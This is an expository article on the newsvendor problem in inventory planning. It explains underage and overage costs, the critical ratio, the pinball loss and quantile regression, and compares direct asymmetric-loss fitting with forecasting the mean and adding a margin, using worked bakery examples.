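# Newsvendor costs as asymmetric loss functions for demand forecasting

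## The newsvendor problem and its two costs

The newsvendor problem is the choice of how much of a product to stock for a single selling period before demand is known. The standard example is a newspaper seller who buys copies in the morning and cannot get more during the day. Copies left at closing time are worth little or nothing, and the seller loses a sale when a customer arrives after the last copy has gone. Sellers of fresh food, fashion goods and Christmas trees face the same problem. Older papers call it the newsboy problem.

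Demand forecasting models usually estimate average demand, which is seldom the best amount to order. When a missed sale costs the seller more than a leftover unit, stocking more than the average is usually more profitable. A forecaster can build this difference into the model by using the two costs as an asymmetric loss function, which penalises forecast errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other.

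*Operational Research* (2023), a broad review of that field, traces the newsvendor problem, which was named later, to a banking application in the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth's *The mathematical theory of banking*, read to the British Association in 1886 and published in 1888. A bank has to keep enough cash to pay depositors whose withdrawals it cannot predict, yet cash in the vault earns nothing. Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak set out the general inventory version in 1951.

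### What a missing unit and a leftover unit cost

A seller orders q units for a period in which demand is D, paying c for each unit and selling it at price p. If D exceeds q, the seller loses the p − c that each missing unit would have earned, which is the underage cost, c_u. If D is less than q, each surplus unit brings in nothing and the seller loses the c paid for it, which is the overage cost, c_o.

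Real sellers usually have to add something to one or both. A leftover may fetch a salvage value s, such as a marked-down price at the end of the day or a refund from the publisher. It may instead cost money to get rid of, a disposal fee w. And a customer who finds the shelf empty may think worse of the shop and come back less often, which puts a value g on lost goodwill. With all of these included,

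c_u = p − c + g

c_o = c − s + w.

Rent and wages stay out of both lines as long as they are the same whatever the seller orders.

Huber (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods*, lists these costs for a bakery. The bakery loses what it spent on producing and delivering an unsold loaf, and must then pay a waste collector or give the loaf to charity. When bread runs out, the bakery loses revenue at once and may also lose some customer loyalty, which is much harder to price. *Inventory, Production, and Supply Chain Management*, a textbook chapter for the optimisation software LINGO, uses the example of a parka that costs 60, sells for 140 and fetches 40 if left over after the season. Here c_u is 80 and c_o is only 20.

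Lost margin is easy to count twice. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) defines the seller's cost as purchases minus revenue from units sold, plus a penalty for each unit short, and requires the penalty to be at least the lost opportunity, price minus salvage value. But this cost already reflects missed sales, because it subtracts revenue only for units sold. The penalty should cover only lost goodwill; otherwise c_u is too high and the seller over-orders.

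The names of the two costs vary. Many papers call the overage cost, c_o, the "holding cost", which is misleading when the seller does not keep unsold goods. For example, Oroojlooyjadid, Snyder and Takáč (2016), in *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem*, write that the seller must discard unsold goods and thereby incurs a holding cost. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) likewise says that ordering too much leads to holding costs. The label probably comes from multi-period models, where leftover stock stays in the warehouse until the next period. *Operational Research* notes that the best stock level in a standard model of that kind has the same form as the newsvendor order, with the holding cost in place of the overage cost.

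For a perishable product, "holding cost" normally means the money lost when an unsold unit is thrown away. This can be much larger than the cost of keeping a unit in stock. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (Khokhlov, 2026) uses data from a clothing manufacturer, with prices scaled so that a garment sells for 100 and costs 60 to make. Keeping a garment for a period of seven working days costs 2.8, including storage, spoilage and the cost of capital. If the garment became worthless at the end of the period, the loss would be the full 60.

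### From the two costs to the best order

Once demand is known, the newsvendor cost of the period is

c_u × max(D − q, 0) + c_o × max(q − D, 0).

The first term is the cost of any shortage and the second is the cost of any surplus, so at most one can be positive. The error u = D − q, which is often convenient to work with, is positive when the seller orders too little and negative when the seller orders too much. The seller's profit equals (p − c)D, the profit from an order that matches demand exactly, minus the newsvendor cost. Since (p − c)D does not depend on q, the order that minimizes expected cost also maximizes expected profit.

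To find that order, we need the cumulative distribution function F(q), which is the probability that demand is q or less. F(q) rises from 0 to 1 as q grows.

Now suppose the seller has settled on q and considers adding one more small unit. With probability 1 − F(q) demand exceeds q, the extra unit sells, and the cost falls by c_u. With probability F(q) the extra unit is left over, and the cost rises by c_o. The slope of the expected cost, meaning its change per extra unit ordered, is therefore

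c_o F(q) − c_u (1 − F(q)).

While the slope is negative, another unit pays for itself on average. The seller should go on adding units until the slope reaches zero:

c_o F(q) = c_u (1 − F(q))

(c_u + c_o) F(q) = c_u

F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o) = τ.

The fraction τ is the critical ratio, which many textbooks call the critical fractile. It is the probability that the best order meets all of the period's demand. This order minimizes the expected cost because F never decreases, so the slope of the expected cost never falls as it goes from −c_u at very small orders to c_o at very large ones. The expected cost is therefore convex, which Rossi's textbook *Inventory Analytics* (2021) proves formally.

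The best order is the τ-quantile of demand, whatever the shape of the distribution. The τ-quantile is the smallest value that demand stays at or below with probability at least τ. For example, the 0.5-quantile is the median, and demand exceeds the 0.9-quantile at most one day in ten.

The words "smallest" and "at least" matter when demand comes in whole units, because F then rises in jumps and may never equal τ exactly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a course note from 2014, describes a gift shop that buys a dated Christmas ornament for 55, sells it for 80 and clears leftovers at 40, so c_u = 25, c_o = 15 and τ = 0.625. The shop expects to sell 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments, with probabilities 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25. The chance that demand is 6 or less is 0.45, which is below τ, and the chance that it is 7 or less is 0.75, which is above it, so the shop should order 7. That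 order also gives the highest expected profit, 149, compared with 142 for an order of 6 and 144 for an order of 8.

### A running example

Suppose a shop buys each loaf for 1 and sells it for 4. Unsold loaves are worth nothing, disposal is free, and we ignore lost goodwill. Then c_u = 3, c_o = 1 and τ = 3/4 = 0.75. Daily demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20.

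If demand is normal, its τ-quantile is the mean plus z standard deviations, where z is the τ-quantile of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For τ = 0.75, z is about 0.674, so the best order is 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113.5 loaves.

| Order | Chance of meeting all demand | Expected shortage | Expected surplus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.31 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 45.8 |
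| 100 (the mean) | 0.50 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 31.9 |
| 113.5 (the best order) | 0.75 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 25.4 |
| 130 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 30.6 | 32.3 |

Ordering the best quantity instead of the mean saves about 6.5 a day, a fifth of the newsvendor cost. It raises the shop's total expected profit by only a little over 2%, from about 268 a day to 275. The shop also throws away twice as many loaves as it would if it ordered the mean. The extra waste is worth it at these prices, though a shop with a waste target might object.

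The 0.75 is the share of days on which the shop meets all demand. It sells out on the other one day in four, but usually misses only a few customers then, so over time it serves about 97% of demand.

Small changes in the components can change the best order considerably. If the supplier took leftovers back at 0.50, c_o would fall to 0.50 and the best order would rise to about 121. A disposal fee of 0.50 per loaf would lower it to about 109. The best order can also be lower than expected sales. At a price of 1.50, the margin is only 0.50, τ is one third, and the shop should order about 91. Whether leftovers keep at all has the largest effect. For the garment in Khokhlov's data, the critical ratio is 0.40 if unsold pieces become worthless and, by the formula in the same paper, 0.93 if they go back into stock.

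Simulation also supports the formula. Rossi used c_u = 5 and c_o = 1, with a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. The calculated order was 110, with an expected cost of 14.99. Over a thousand simulated periods, that order had an average cost of 15.01.

### Why daily baked goods fit the model

Few products meet the model's conditions as well as bread does. In the model, the seller orders once, before demand is known, and cannot carry leftovers into the next period. Huber describes a large German bakery chain with a central production facility and more than 150 shops. Each shop orders in the evening for delivery the next morning and cannot reorder during the day. Most of the goods have a shelf life of one day, and the shop discards what remains at closing time, so each day is a separate newsvendor problem. The model fits products that last several days less well, and even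 a bakery may struggle to estimate c_u.

However, the chain does not know F. It has records of past demand, and it knows the weekday, the weather and the shop's location, which help predict the next day's demand. The demand distribution on a wet Tuesday differs from the one on a sunny Saturday, so the quantile the shop needs changes from day to day, and the chain has to estimate it with a model.

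### The newsvendor cost as a loss function

A loss function takes a forecast and the actual outcome, and returns a number for how bad the error was. The most familiar one is squared error, which equals 100 for a miss of ten units in either direction. The newsvendor cost is also a loss function if we treat q as a forecast. With the prices in the running example, it is 30 when the forecast is ten loaves too low and 10 when it is ten loaves too high.

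A forecasting model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. It turns what the seller knows beforehand, the inputs x, into a forecast q(x). Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the average loss on past data as small as possible. For n past days with inputs x_i and demands d_i, Huber fits models by minimising

(1/n) Σ [ c_u × max(d_i − q(x_i), 0) + c_o × max(q(x_i) − d_i, 0) ].

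A neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple functions, can have thousands of parameters, and the computer has to search for good values step by step. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The computer starts with random parameters, calculates the loss, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect it, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. The researchers also add a penalty on large parameters to keep the network from learning chance patterns from past days that will not recur.

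In the simplest case, the model ignores all inputs and has a single parameter, the same order for every day. Suppose demand on five past days was 80, 95, 100, 110 and 125 loaves. At c_u = 3 and c_o = 1, an order of 100 would have cost 26 a day on average, an order of 110 would have cost 20, and an order of 125 would have cost 23. No other order has a lower average cost than 110, so 110 is the fitted value. It is also the 0.75-quantile of the five demands, since four of the five days lie at or below it and only three lie at or below 100. The shop did not have to assume that demand follows a bell curve or any other shape, although five days are far too few to trust the answer.

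## What each loss function makes a forecast estimate

The five days of demand at the end of the last section (80, 95, 100, 110 and 125 loaves) give a different fitted order under each loss. If the shop chooses a single order to minimize squared error, it gets 102, the mean. Minimizing absolute error, which counts each loaf over or under equally, gives 100, the median. Minimizing the newsvendor cost, with c_u = 3 and c_o = 1, gives 110.

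| Order | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average newsvendor cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| 102 | 226 | 12.4 | 24.8 |
| 110 | 290 | 14.0 | 20.0 |

Each order is the best in one column, so the best forecast depends on the loss function.

### The mean, the median and the quantile

With enough data, the fitted number approaches the value of q with the lowest expected loss. For squared error, that loss is E[(D − q)²], where E means the average over all possible demands. Its slope as q grows is

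−2 E[D − q] = 2(q − E[D]).

The slope is negative below the mean E[D] and positive above it, so the mean is the best forecast.

Absolute error is the newsvendor cost with the overage cost c_o and the underage cost c_u both equal to 1. The slope of the expected cost, c_o F(q) − c_u (1 − F(q)), is then 2F(q) − 1. This is zero where F(q) = 1/2, so the median minimizes expected absolute error.

The pinball loss charges τ for each unit of under-forecast and 1 − τ for each unit of over-forecast. In terms of the error u = D − q, it is

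τ × max(u, 0) + (1 − τ) × max(−u, 0).

The pinball loss sets the underage cost to τ and the overage cost to 1 − τ. The slope of the expected loss is then F(q) − τ, so the expected loss is lowest at the τ-quantile. At τ = 1/2, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the quantile is the median.

The slopes also explain why the mean is sensitive to unusual days. Under squared error, a day's contribution to the slope grows with the distance between its demand and q, while under the other two losses it depends only on whether demand was above or below q. If the busiest of the five days had brought 225 customers for bread instead of 125, the mean would rise from 102 to 122, while the median would stay at 100 and the 0.75-quantile at 110.

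The same is true when the model has inputs. It learns the mean, median or quantile of demand for each combination of input values if it is flexible enough, and otherwise can only approximate it.

Poisson deviance, a common loss for count data, makes a forecast estimate the mean, just as squared error does. A forecaster who switches from squared error to Poisson deviance because demand comes in whole units is still forecasting average demand.

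### The newsvendor cost is a scaled pinball loss

The definition τ = c_u/(c_u + c_o) can be rearranged to give c_u = (c_u + c_o)τ and c_o = (c_u + c_o)(1 − τ). Putting these into the newsvendor cost,

c_u × max(u, 0) + c_o × max(−u, 0)

= (c_u + c_o) × [τ × max(u, 0) + (1 − τ) × max(−u, 0)].

The term in brackets is the pinball loss, so the newsvendor cost is (c_u + c_o) times the pinball loss every day, not just on average. In the table, an order of 110 has an average pinball loss of 5, so its average cost is 4 × 5 = 20.

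A seller can therefore use any software that fits quantiles, enter τ, and multiply the reported loss by c_u + c_o to express it in money. The function has several names, including check loss, tick loss and "linlin" loss, short for linear on both sides.

There is also a form with an absolute value. Since max(u, 0) = (|u| + u)/2 and max(−u, 0) = (|u| − u)/2, the newsvendor cost equals

((c_u + c_o)/2)|u| + ((c_u − c_o)/2)u.

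For the loaves, this is 2|u| + u, which gives 30 for a shortage of ten and 10 for a surplus of ten, as before. The first term is symmetric and by itself would make the median the best order. The second term is linear. When c_u is larger than c_o, it lowers the cost of higher orders, so the best order moves up from the median. When the two costs are equal, the second term is zero. The only corner is in |u|, so a smooth version needs to replace only that term. Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024) build their approximation this way in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*.

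### From Granger to supermarket sales

The link between unequal linear costs and quantiles is much older than the name "pinball". In *Quantile regression 40 years on* (2017), the econometrician Roger Koenker dates it at least to Edgeworth's work of 1888.

Forecasters were slow to adopt asymmetric costs. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), the economist Clive Granger pointed out that both theory and practice usually assumed squared costs, although real costs in economics and management are often asymmetric. Granger proposed adding a constant to the usual forecast, a method he called useful although suboptimal, and derived an expression for the constant when the cost is linear and asymmetric. In the running example, the constant is 13.5 loaves, the gap between mean demand and the best order.

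Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, identified two limits of Granger's result, which assumes that demand is equally uncertain in every period and that the cost depends only on the size and sign of the error. They showed that when the uncertainty varies, the margin has to vary with it. If Saturday's demand had a standard deviation of 40 loaves instead of 20, the margin for Saturday would be 27 loaves. They also noted that when the cost is linear, demand need not be normally distributed, because the forecaster can take the τ-quantile from whatever distribution demand has.

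*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) introduced a way to estimate such quantiles from inputs by extending the ordinary sample quantile to linear models. The method, now known as quantile regression, chooses the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss. Statisticians had long fitted lines by minimising absolute error, which estimates the median, but Koenker recalls no earlier sign of interest in other quantiles.

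Quantile regression has a property that is easy to check. Suppose a linear model with an intercept and p coefficients has been fitted to n days, and N of those days have demand strictly below the fitted value. Barring coincidences in the data, Koenker shows that

N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n.

In the five-day example, p = 1 and N = 3, so τ must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, which it does. When a model has few coefficients and is fitted to many days, the share of those days with demand below the forecast is therefore close to τ, even if the inputs don't help predict demand. A seller learns very little from finding that such a model's orders would have met all demand on 75% of the days used to fit it.

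Also in 1978, *Forecasting the Product of Two Time Series with a Linear Asymmetric Error Cost Function*, which appeared in *Management Science*, applies the idea to demand in a hospital food service. It models demand as the product of two series, which might be the number of patients and the share who choose a dish. Even if both series are normal, their product generally is not, so a margin based on the normal curve would be wrong. The method instead sets each forecast at a quantile of the product's distribution. This is very close to a newsvendor forecast for a perishable good, though it models the whole distribution first and then takes the quantile.

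Taylor (2007), in *Forecasting daily supermarket sales using exponentially weighted quantile regression*, studied sales that were volatile and skewed, both to a degree that changed over time. Taylor's method gives recent days more weight in the pinball loss, in effect updating an estimate of the whole distribution F as new sales come in. Taylor used the quantiles to build forecast intervals for setting safety stock, but the gains over traditional methods were clearest when the quantiles were used to produce a robust forecast of the centre of demand. The study therefore supports quantile methods for supermarket data, but it is weak evidence on how much a seller saves by ordering at τ. Bruzda (2016), in *Quantile Forecasting in Operational Planning and Inventory Management*, addressed the seller's problem more directly by comparing 26 procedures for forecasting the quantiles that set reorder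 points and newsvendor orders.

### Scoring a forecast by a matching loss

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), the statistician Tilmann Gneiting argues that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the loss function in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. If they name a quantity, that quantity must minimise the expected score, whatever the distribution. Gneiting calls such a score consistent for that quantity.

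A simulation in the same paper shows what happens otherwise. Gneiting generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile, heavily skewed asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process and forecast the true mean for each day, while the "optimist" always forecast 5 and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But on absolute error, the pessimist scored 0.96 and the statistician 0.97. The pessimist did better despite using no information because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the statistician had forecast the mean. The median was 0.455 times the mean. When a fourth forecaster used the statistician's knowledge to forecast the median, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

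A seller who compares models by root mean squared error can easily choose the wrong one. In the running example, that error is 20 for an order of 100 loaves and about 24.1 for the best order of 113.5, so the seller would reject the order that saves a fifth of the newsvendor cost. Absolute error would also favor the order of 100.

The rule leaves more freedom than it may seem to. Gneiting's *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (2011) reviews proofs that, under mild conditions, a loss leads to the τ-quantile for every distribution only if it has the form

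τ × (g(D) − g(q)) when q ≤ D

(1 − τ) × (g(q) − g(D)) when q > D,

where g is a function that never decreases. Setting g(q) = q gives the pinball loss. Gneiting's lecture slides, *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, use a wind farm as an example. Errors in forecasting the wind cost money in proportion to the error in power, which rises with the cube of wind speed up to a limit. The best forecast of wind speed is nevertheless still a quantile, at the level set by the two cost rates.

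For the same reason, a forecaster can fit the logarithm of demand under the pinball loss, exponentiate the forecast, and still have a forecast of the τ-quantile of demand, but exponentiating a forecast of mean log demand does not give a forecast of mean demand.

This assumes that the forecaster knows the two costs when making the forecast. If several users with different costs share one forecast, no single number will suit them all. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that forecasters generally need to supply the whole distribution, since the mean is the right forecast only in a very limited class of situations.

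### Equal costs and skewed demand

When a seller's two costs are equal, τ = 1/2 and the best order is the median, which can differ from the mean. The two coincide when demand is symmetric, so the running example doesn't show the difference. Granger's theorems cover this case. Under fairly general conditions, the mean needs no adjustment if demand and cost are both symmetric.

Demand for slow-selling products is often skewed, because it cannot fall below zero but is occasionally very high. Suppose a shop sold 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 of a certain cake on five days, without running out. The mean is 7 and the median is 4. If each unsold cake and each missed sale costs 1, ordering 4 cakes a day costs 4.2 a day on average and ordering 7 costs 5.2, almost a quarter more.

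The best order can be below the mean even when the underage cost is higher than the overage cost. In the same cake example, with c_u = 3 and c_o = 1, the best order is the 0.75-quantile, which is 6, but one day with demand for 20 cakes raises the mean above 6.

Percentage error divides each absolute error by that day's demand. Gneiting cites three surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of business respondents used it. For the cake, the forecast with the lowest average percentage error is 3, which is below even the median. Gneiting explains that weighting a loss by a function of the outcome changes which forecast minimizes it. Here the weight is 1/D, so the best forecast is the median of a distribution that gives low-demand days more weight. A shop that chose its forecasting model by percentage error would tend to run out of cake.

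### When several orders tie

The τ-quantile is unique when F rises steadily through τ, but F is flat between whole numbers when demand is a whole number. If F equals τ on a flat stretch, every order along it has the same expected cost. In the ornament example, the chance that demand is 7 or less is 0.75. If the shop's critical ratio were 0.75 instead of 0.625, c_u would be three times c_o. An eighth ornament would then have a 0.25 chance of saving c_u and a 0.75 chance of costing c_o, so orders of 7 and 8 would have the same expected cost.

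Past data can produce ties for the lowest average cost even when the true demand distribution has a single best order. With four days of 80, 95, 110 and 125 loaves and τ = 0.75, every order from 110 to 125 has the same lowest average cost, 22.5. The smallest of these orders, 110, is the τ-quantile, and for a perishable product it also leaves the least waste. Fitting software may return another value in the range, so two programs can differ by as much as 15 loaves and both be correct. Squared error never produces such ties because its average has a single lowest point.

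### What the size of the costs does

Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which forecast minimises it, so for a single product only the ratio of c_u to c_o matters. Costs of 3 and 1 lead to the same order as costs of 300 and 100. But if the model is fitted with a penalty on large parameters, as in the neural networks of Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues, multiplying both costs by 100 makes the penalty 100 times weaker relative to the loss, unless the forecaster also multiplies the penalty by 100.

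The size of the costs matters much more when one model forecasts many products, because the total loss is then a sum of pinball losses, each multiplied by that product's c_u + c_o. Unlike the weights in percentage error, these multipliers do not shift the target for any one product, because they depend on the product and not on its realized demand. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to fit every product separately would find each product's quantile whatever the multipliers.

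Most shared models have to compromise. Suppose a shop normally sells equal numbers of rolls, with costs of 0.30 and 0.10, and pastries, with costs of 3 and 1. Both have τ = 0.75. The model multiplies normal sales by a single factor on the day before a public holiday, and the two products really need different factors. An error of one pastry counts ten times as much as an error of one roll. Setting the slope of the total expected cost to zero gives

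F_pastry = 0.75 − 0.1 × (F_roll − 0.75),

where each F is the chance that the order meets all of that product's demand. Since F_roll lies between 0 and 1, F_pastry must lie between 0.725 and 0.825. The pastries get almost exactly the order they need, and the rolls may be far off in either direction.

If the shop wants the lowest total cost, this compromise is right. If it also cares about always having rolls, it can fit the plain pinball loss, which counts a unit of either product equally, or give the model a separate holiday factor for each product. If products have different critical ratios, the model must be able to distinguish them. Otherwise it can only give them all the same order, which may not be the right quantile for any of them.

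## When unequal costs justify an asymmetric loss

The newsvendor cost leads a model to the τ-quantile of demand, but that alone is no reason to fit a model under it. A seller can also forecast mean demand with a symmetric loss and add a margin afterwards, as Granger proposed. The case for fitting under the asymmetric loss has four premises:

1. The seller orders the quantity that the model forecasts.
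2. The two costs are roughly linear, and the seller roughly knows them.
3. Forecast errors are large enough for the choice of order to matter.
4. Fitting the model under the newsvendor cost (direct fit) leads to cheaper orders than fitting it under a symmetric loss and adding a margin (fit-then-correct).

Premises 1 to 3 support ordering a quantile by whatever method. Changing the loss also requires premise 4, which is the most doubtful.

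### Other users of the forecast

A small bakery may use its forecast only to set the order. In a larger company, the finance department also budgets revenue from the forecast and managers plan shifts around it, and both usually need it to be unbiased.

In the running example, the best order is 113.5 loaves, but expected sales are only 97. If finance used the order as a sales forecast, it would budget 454 a day in revenue when the average is 388. The deliberate margin of 13.5 loaves would also add up to about 405 loaves over 30 days, whereas the random errors of an unbiased forecast would largely cancel.

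This is a good objection to giving everyone the same number, but the company can produce two. Finance and the manager who staffs the counter get expected sales or demand, while the bakers, who must make whatever the shop orders, get the order quantity. Two separately fitted models may give inconsistent estimates, for instance of a holiday's effect. Fit-then-correct avoids this because the order is always the mean forecast plus a visible margin. Liu, Letchford and Svetunkov (2022), in *Newsvendor problems*, add that keeping the two stages separate lets forecasters and inventory specialists work independently, which makes an organisation easier to manage.

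A planner who doesn't know that the forecast already contains a margin may add a second one. In the running example, that would raise the order to 127 loaves and the expected cost from 25.4 to 30.3 a day, losing three quarters of the saving compared with ordering the mean.

Planners do seem to lean this way. Franses, Legerstee and Paap (2017), in *Estimating loss functions of experts*, studied a pharmaceutical company whose experts in 35 countries revised statistical forecasts of monthly sales for 1,038 products. Assuming normally distributed sales, they estimated how heavily each expert weighted forecasts that were too low against forecasts that were too high. Of the 35 experts, 26 gave significantly more weight to forecasts that were too low, and none gave significantly more to forecasts that were too high. The average weight was 1.4 to 1, which corresponds to a critical ratio of 0.58 and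 would add about four loaves in the running example. The experts were revising ordinary statistical forecasts, and might not have changed a forecast they knew was already high.

Ordering software can make the same mistake. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, warn that an optimistic forecast can inflate stock twice, directly and again when the safety-stock formula treats the forecast's bias as random uncertainty. A company that switches to direct fit should therefore turn off any automatic safety stock for those products, label the output as an order and show mean demand beside it.

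### Whether the costs are linear and known

Under the newsvendor cost, the fiftieth missing loaf costs as much as the first. Liu and colleagues point out that in practice a small shortage may do little harm while a large one damages a company's reputation, and that a shop can often sell a few leftovers at a discount but not many. The seller can then generally no longer calculate the best order's quantile level from two costs alone.

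Nonlinear costs rule out the pinball loss, but the seller can still choose the model's parameters to maximize total profit over past days, whatever the profit function. Liu and colleagues simulated this for a product that cost 8 and sold for 20. Each surplus unit cost a further 4, the seller could resell about 30 of them for 5 each, and the shortage penalty grew with the square of the shortage. Direct fit did at least as well as fit-then-correct. With 40 past observations, it also took about a tenth of the computing time, because fit-then-correct needed a numerical search for the best order after the forecast. If anything, then, nonlinear costs are a reason to prefer direct fit.

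The seller does not need to know the exact costs either. In the running example, if the shop believed the ratio was 4 to 1 when it was 3 to 1, its expected cost would rise by only about 1%.

Some companies can measure the costs instead of guessing them. *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry* (Casadei, Grupp and colleagues, 2025) measures them for Amazon's parcel delivery stations in Europe, which arrange staff and routes from a forecast made a week ahead. Unused labor hours can't be saved for the next day. If the forecast is too low, the station pays for overtime, outside carriers and late deliveries. If it is too high, the station pays for idle staff and cancelled routes. The relative size of these costs varies by location. For example, German stations near the Swiss border pay higher wages, so overstaffing costs them more.

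The researchers modelled each station's cost as two straight lines, one for each direction of error. They argued this was reasonable because past costs per package predicted later ones with 84% accuracy. But a station's average cost per package can be stable from month to month even if large errors cost more per package than small ones. They also reported that warehouses can absorb a volume shortfall of up to 5% for free by offering voluntary time off, so the line for warehouse costs should be flat for small shortfalls. The straight lines are a usable approximation, but the evidence that the costs are linear is weak.

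### How much the better order saves

Suppose demand is normal with standard deviation σ, and the seller orders the mean plus kσ. Write φ(k) for the height of the standard normal curve at k and Φ(k) for the probability below k. The expected shortage is

σ[φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))],

and the expected surplus is larger by kσ. The expected newsvendor cost is therefore

c_o kσ + (c_u + c_o) σ[φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))].

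At the best order, k equals z, the standard normal τ-quantile, and 1 − Φ(z) is c_o/(c_u + c_o). The terms that contain k outside φ then cancel, leaving (c_u + c_o)σφ(z). An order equal to the mean costs (c_u + c_o)σφ(0). Since φ(z) = φ(0) exp(−z²/2), the better order saves a share

1 − exp(−z²/2)

of the newsvendor cost. The table applies this to a shop with a standard deviation of 20 loaves and an overage cost of 1.

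| c_u | τ | Margin over the mean | Cost at the mean | Cost at the best order | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 13.5 | 31.9 | 25.4 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 16.8 | 39.9 | 28.0 | 30% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 25.6 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 56% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 32.9 | 159.6 | 41.3 | 74% |

The percentage savings are the same when surplus costs more than shortage, so τ = 0.25 also saves 20%. An asymmetric loss saves very little when the two costs are close. At 1.5 to 1, a seller would do better to improve the forecast, because cutting the standard deviation by a tenth cuts the cost by a tenth at any cost ratio.

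A smaller σ reduces the amount of money saved but not the share. If the standard deviation of the shop's demand were 2 loaves instead of 20, the right margin at τ = 0.75 would be 1.3 loaves and would save 0.65 a day out of a profit of almost 300. A margin that small would not change the order if the supplier delivered in trays of 20. With the original standard deviation, the shop should still order six trays rather than five, because the expected cost is 26.7 a day with 120 loaves and 31.9 with 100.

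All of these savings come from ordering a different quantity. Fit-then-correct achieves them in full if it adds the right margin, so they are no guide to which loss to use for fitting. This is easy to miss in published results. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (Zhou, Arık and Wang, 2023) compares models trained on total inventory cost with models trained on squared error. When one cost was ten times the other, training on total cost reduced the total cost of supplying a grocery chain's products by as much as 54%. However, the paper set safety stock to zero throughout, so the squared-error models in effect ordered mean demand. At ten to one, the formula gives a saving of 59% from changing the order alone. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the paper's cost included a charge for unsteady orders, but a comparison with no margin on one side cannot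 show that direct fit beats fit-then-correct. With equal costs the advantage was much less reliable, and on monthly industry data a neural network trained on squared error had lower costs than the same network trained on total cost.

The Amazon study, by contrast, is a clear case of fit-then-correct. Casadei and colleagues assume that the existing forecast's errors are normal with a mean of zero, then shift the forecast at each station according to that station's costs. Where one package fewer than forecast costs twice as much as one package more, they shift the forecast down to the one-third quantile, so that volume is below it half as often as above it. The system also compares each week's actual savings with the expected savings and adjusts later shifts to correct for bias or wrong cost estimates.

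In a backtest on 2024 data, the shifts would have saved an estimated $5.1 million, or 19.8%, of the $25.7 million that forecast errors cost. By the formula, a single station would save the same share if its cost ratio were about 3 to 1. A pilot in Italy was planned for January 2025. The backtest suggests that a large company can expect a worthwhile gain without refitting its forecasting model.

### When one margin is enough

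Suppose demand equals m(x) + e, where m(x) is mean demand for that day's inputs and e is an error with the same distribution every day. The τ-quantile of demand is then m(x) plus a constant, the τ-quantile of e. If e is normal, that constant is zσ, where z is the standard normal τ-quantile and σ is the standard deviation of e. With plenty of data, fitting the quantile directly and fitting the mean then adding the constant give the same order.

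In a linear model, this means only the intercept changes. R-bloggers' *An Integrated Method for Estimation and Optimisation* (2021) simulates 100 days of demand as 10 + 1.5x₁ + 5x₂ plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 10. The underage cost is 60 and the overage cost is 6, so τ is 0.909. The true best order has the same slopes but an intercept of about 23.4.

Fitting by maximum profit gave an intercept of 36.5 and a slope of 1.36 on x₁, while quantile regression software gave 36.7 and 1.36. The two should agree because the newsvendor cost is a scaled pinball loss, and the small differences come from the optimization routines. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for linear models and point out that fitting by maximum profit therefore has the known statistical properties of quantile regression. The fitted intercepts are well above the true formula's 23.4, but the fitted slopes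 are lower, so at x₁ = 100, the middle of the data, both fits and the true formula give an order quantity of about 173.

Christoffersen and Diebold showed that the margin has to vary when some days are harder to predict than others. A shop that opens six days a week, with costs of 3 and 1, illustrates what a fixed margin costs. Its forecast of the mean is correct every day, but the standard deviation of the error is 10 loaves from Monday to Friday and 50 on Saturday.

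| Method | Weekday margin | Saturday margin | Cost per weekday | Cost on Saturday | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the mean | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 79.8 | 159.6 |
| One margin from the overall standard deviation | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 | 68.3 | 149.5 |
| One margin from the 0.75-quantile of all errors | 8.0 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 72.8 | 136.9 |
| Separate margins | 6.7 | 33.7 | 12.7 | 63.6 | 127.1 |

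The textbook margin, 0.674 times the overall standard deviation, is so large for weekdays that the shop would do slightly better on those days with no margin. It is also less than half the margin needed on Saturdays. Calculating the margin directly from past errors gives the best single margin for all days, but the shop still sells out on 44% of Saturdays instead of 25%, and its weekly cost is about 8% above the minimum.

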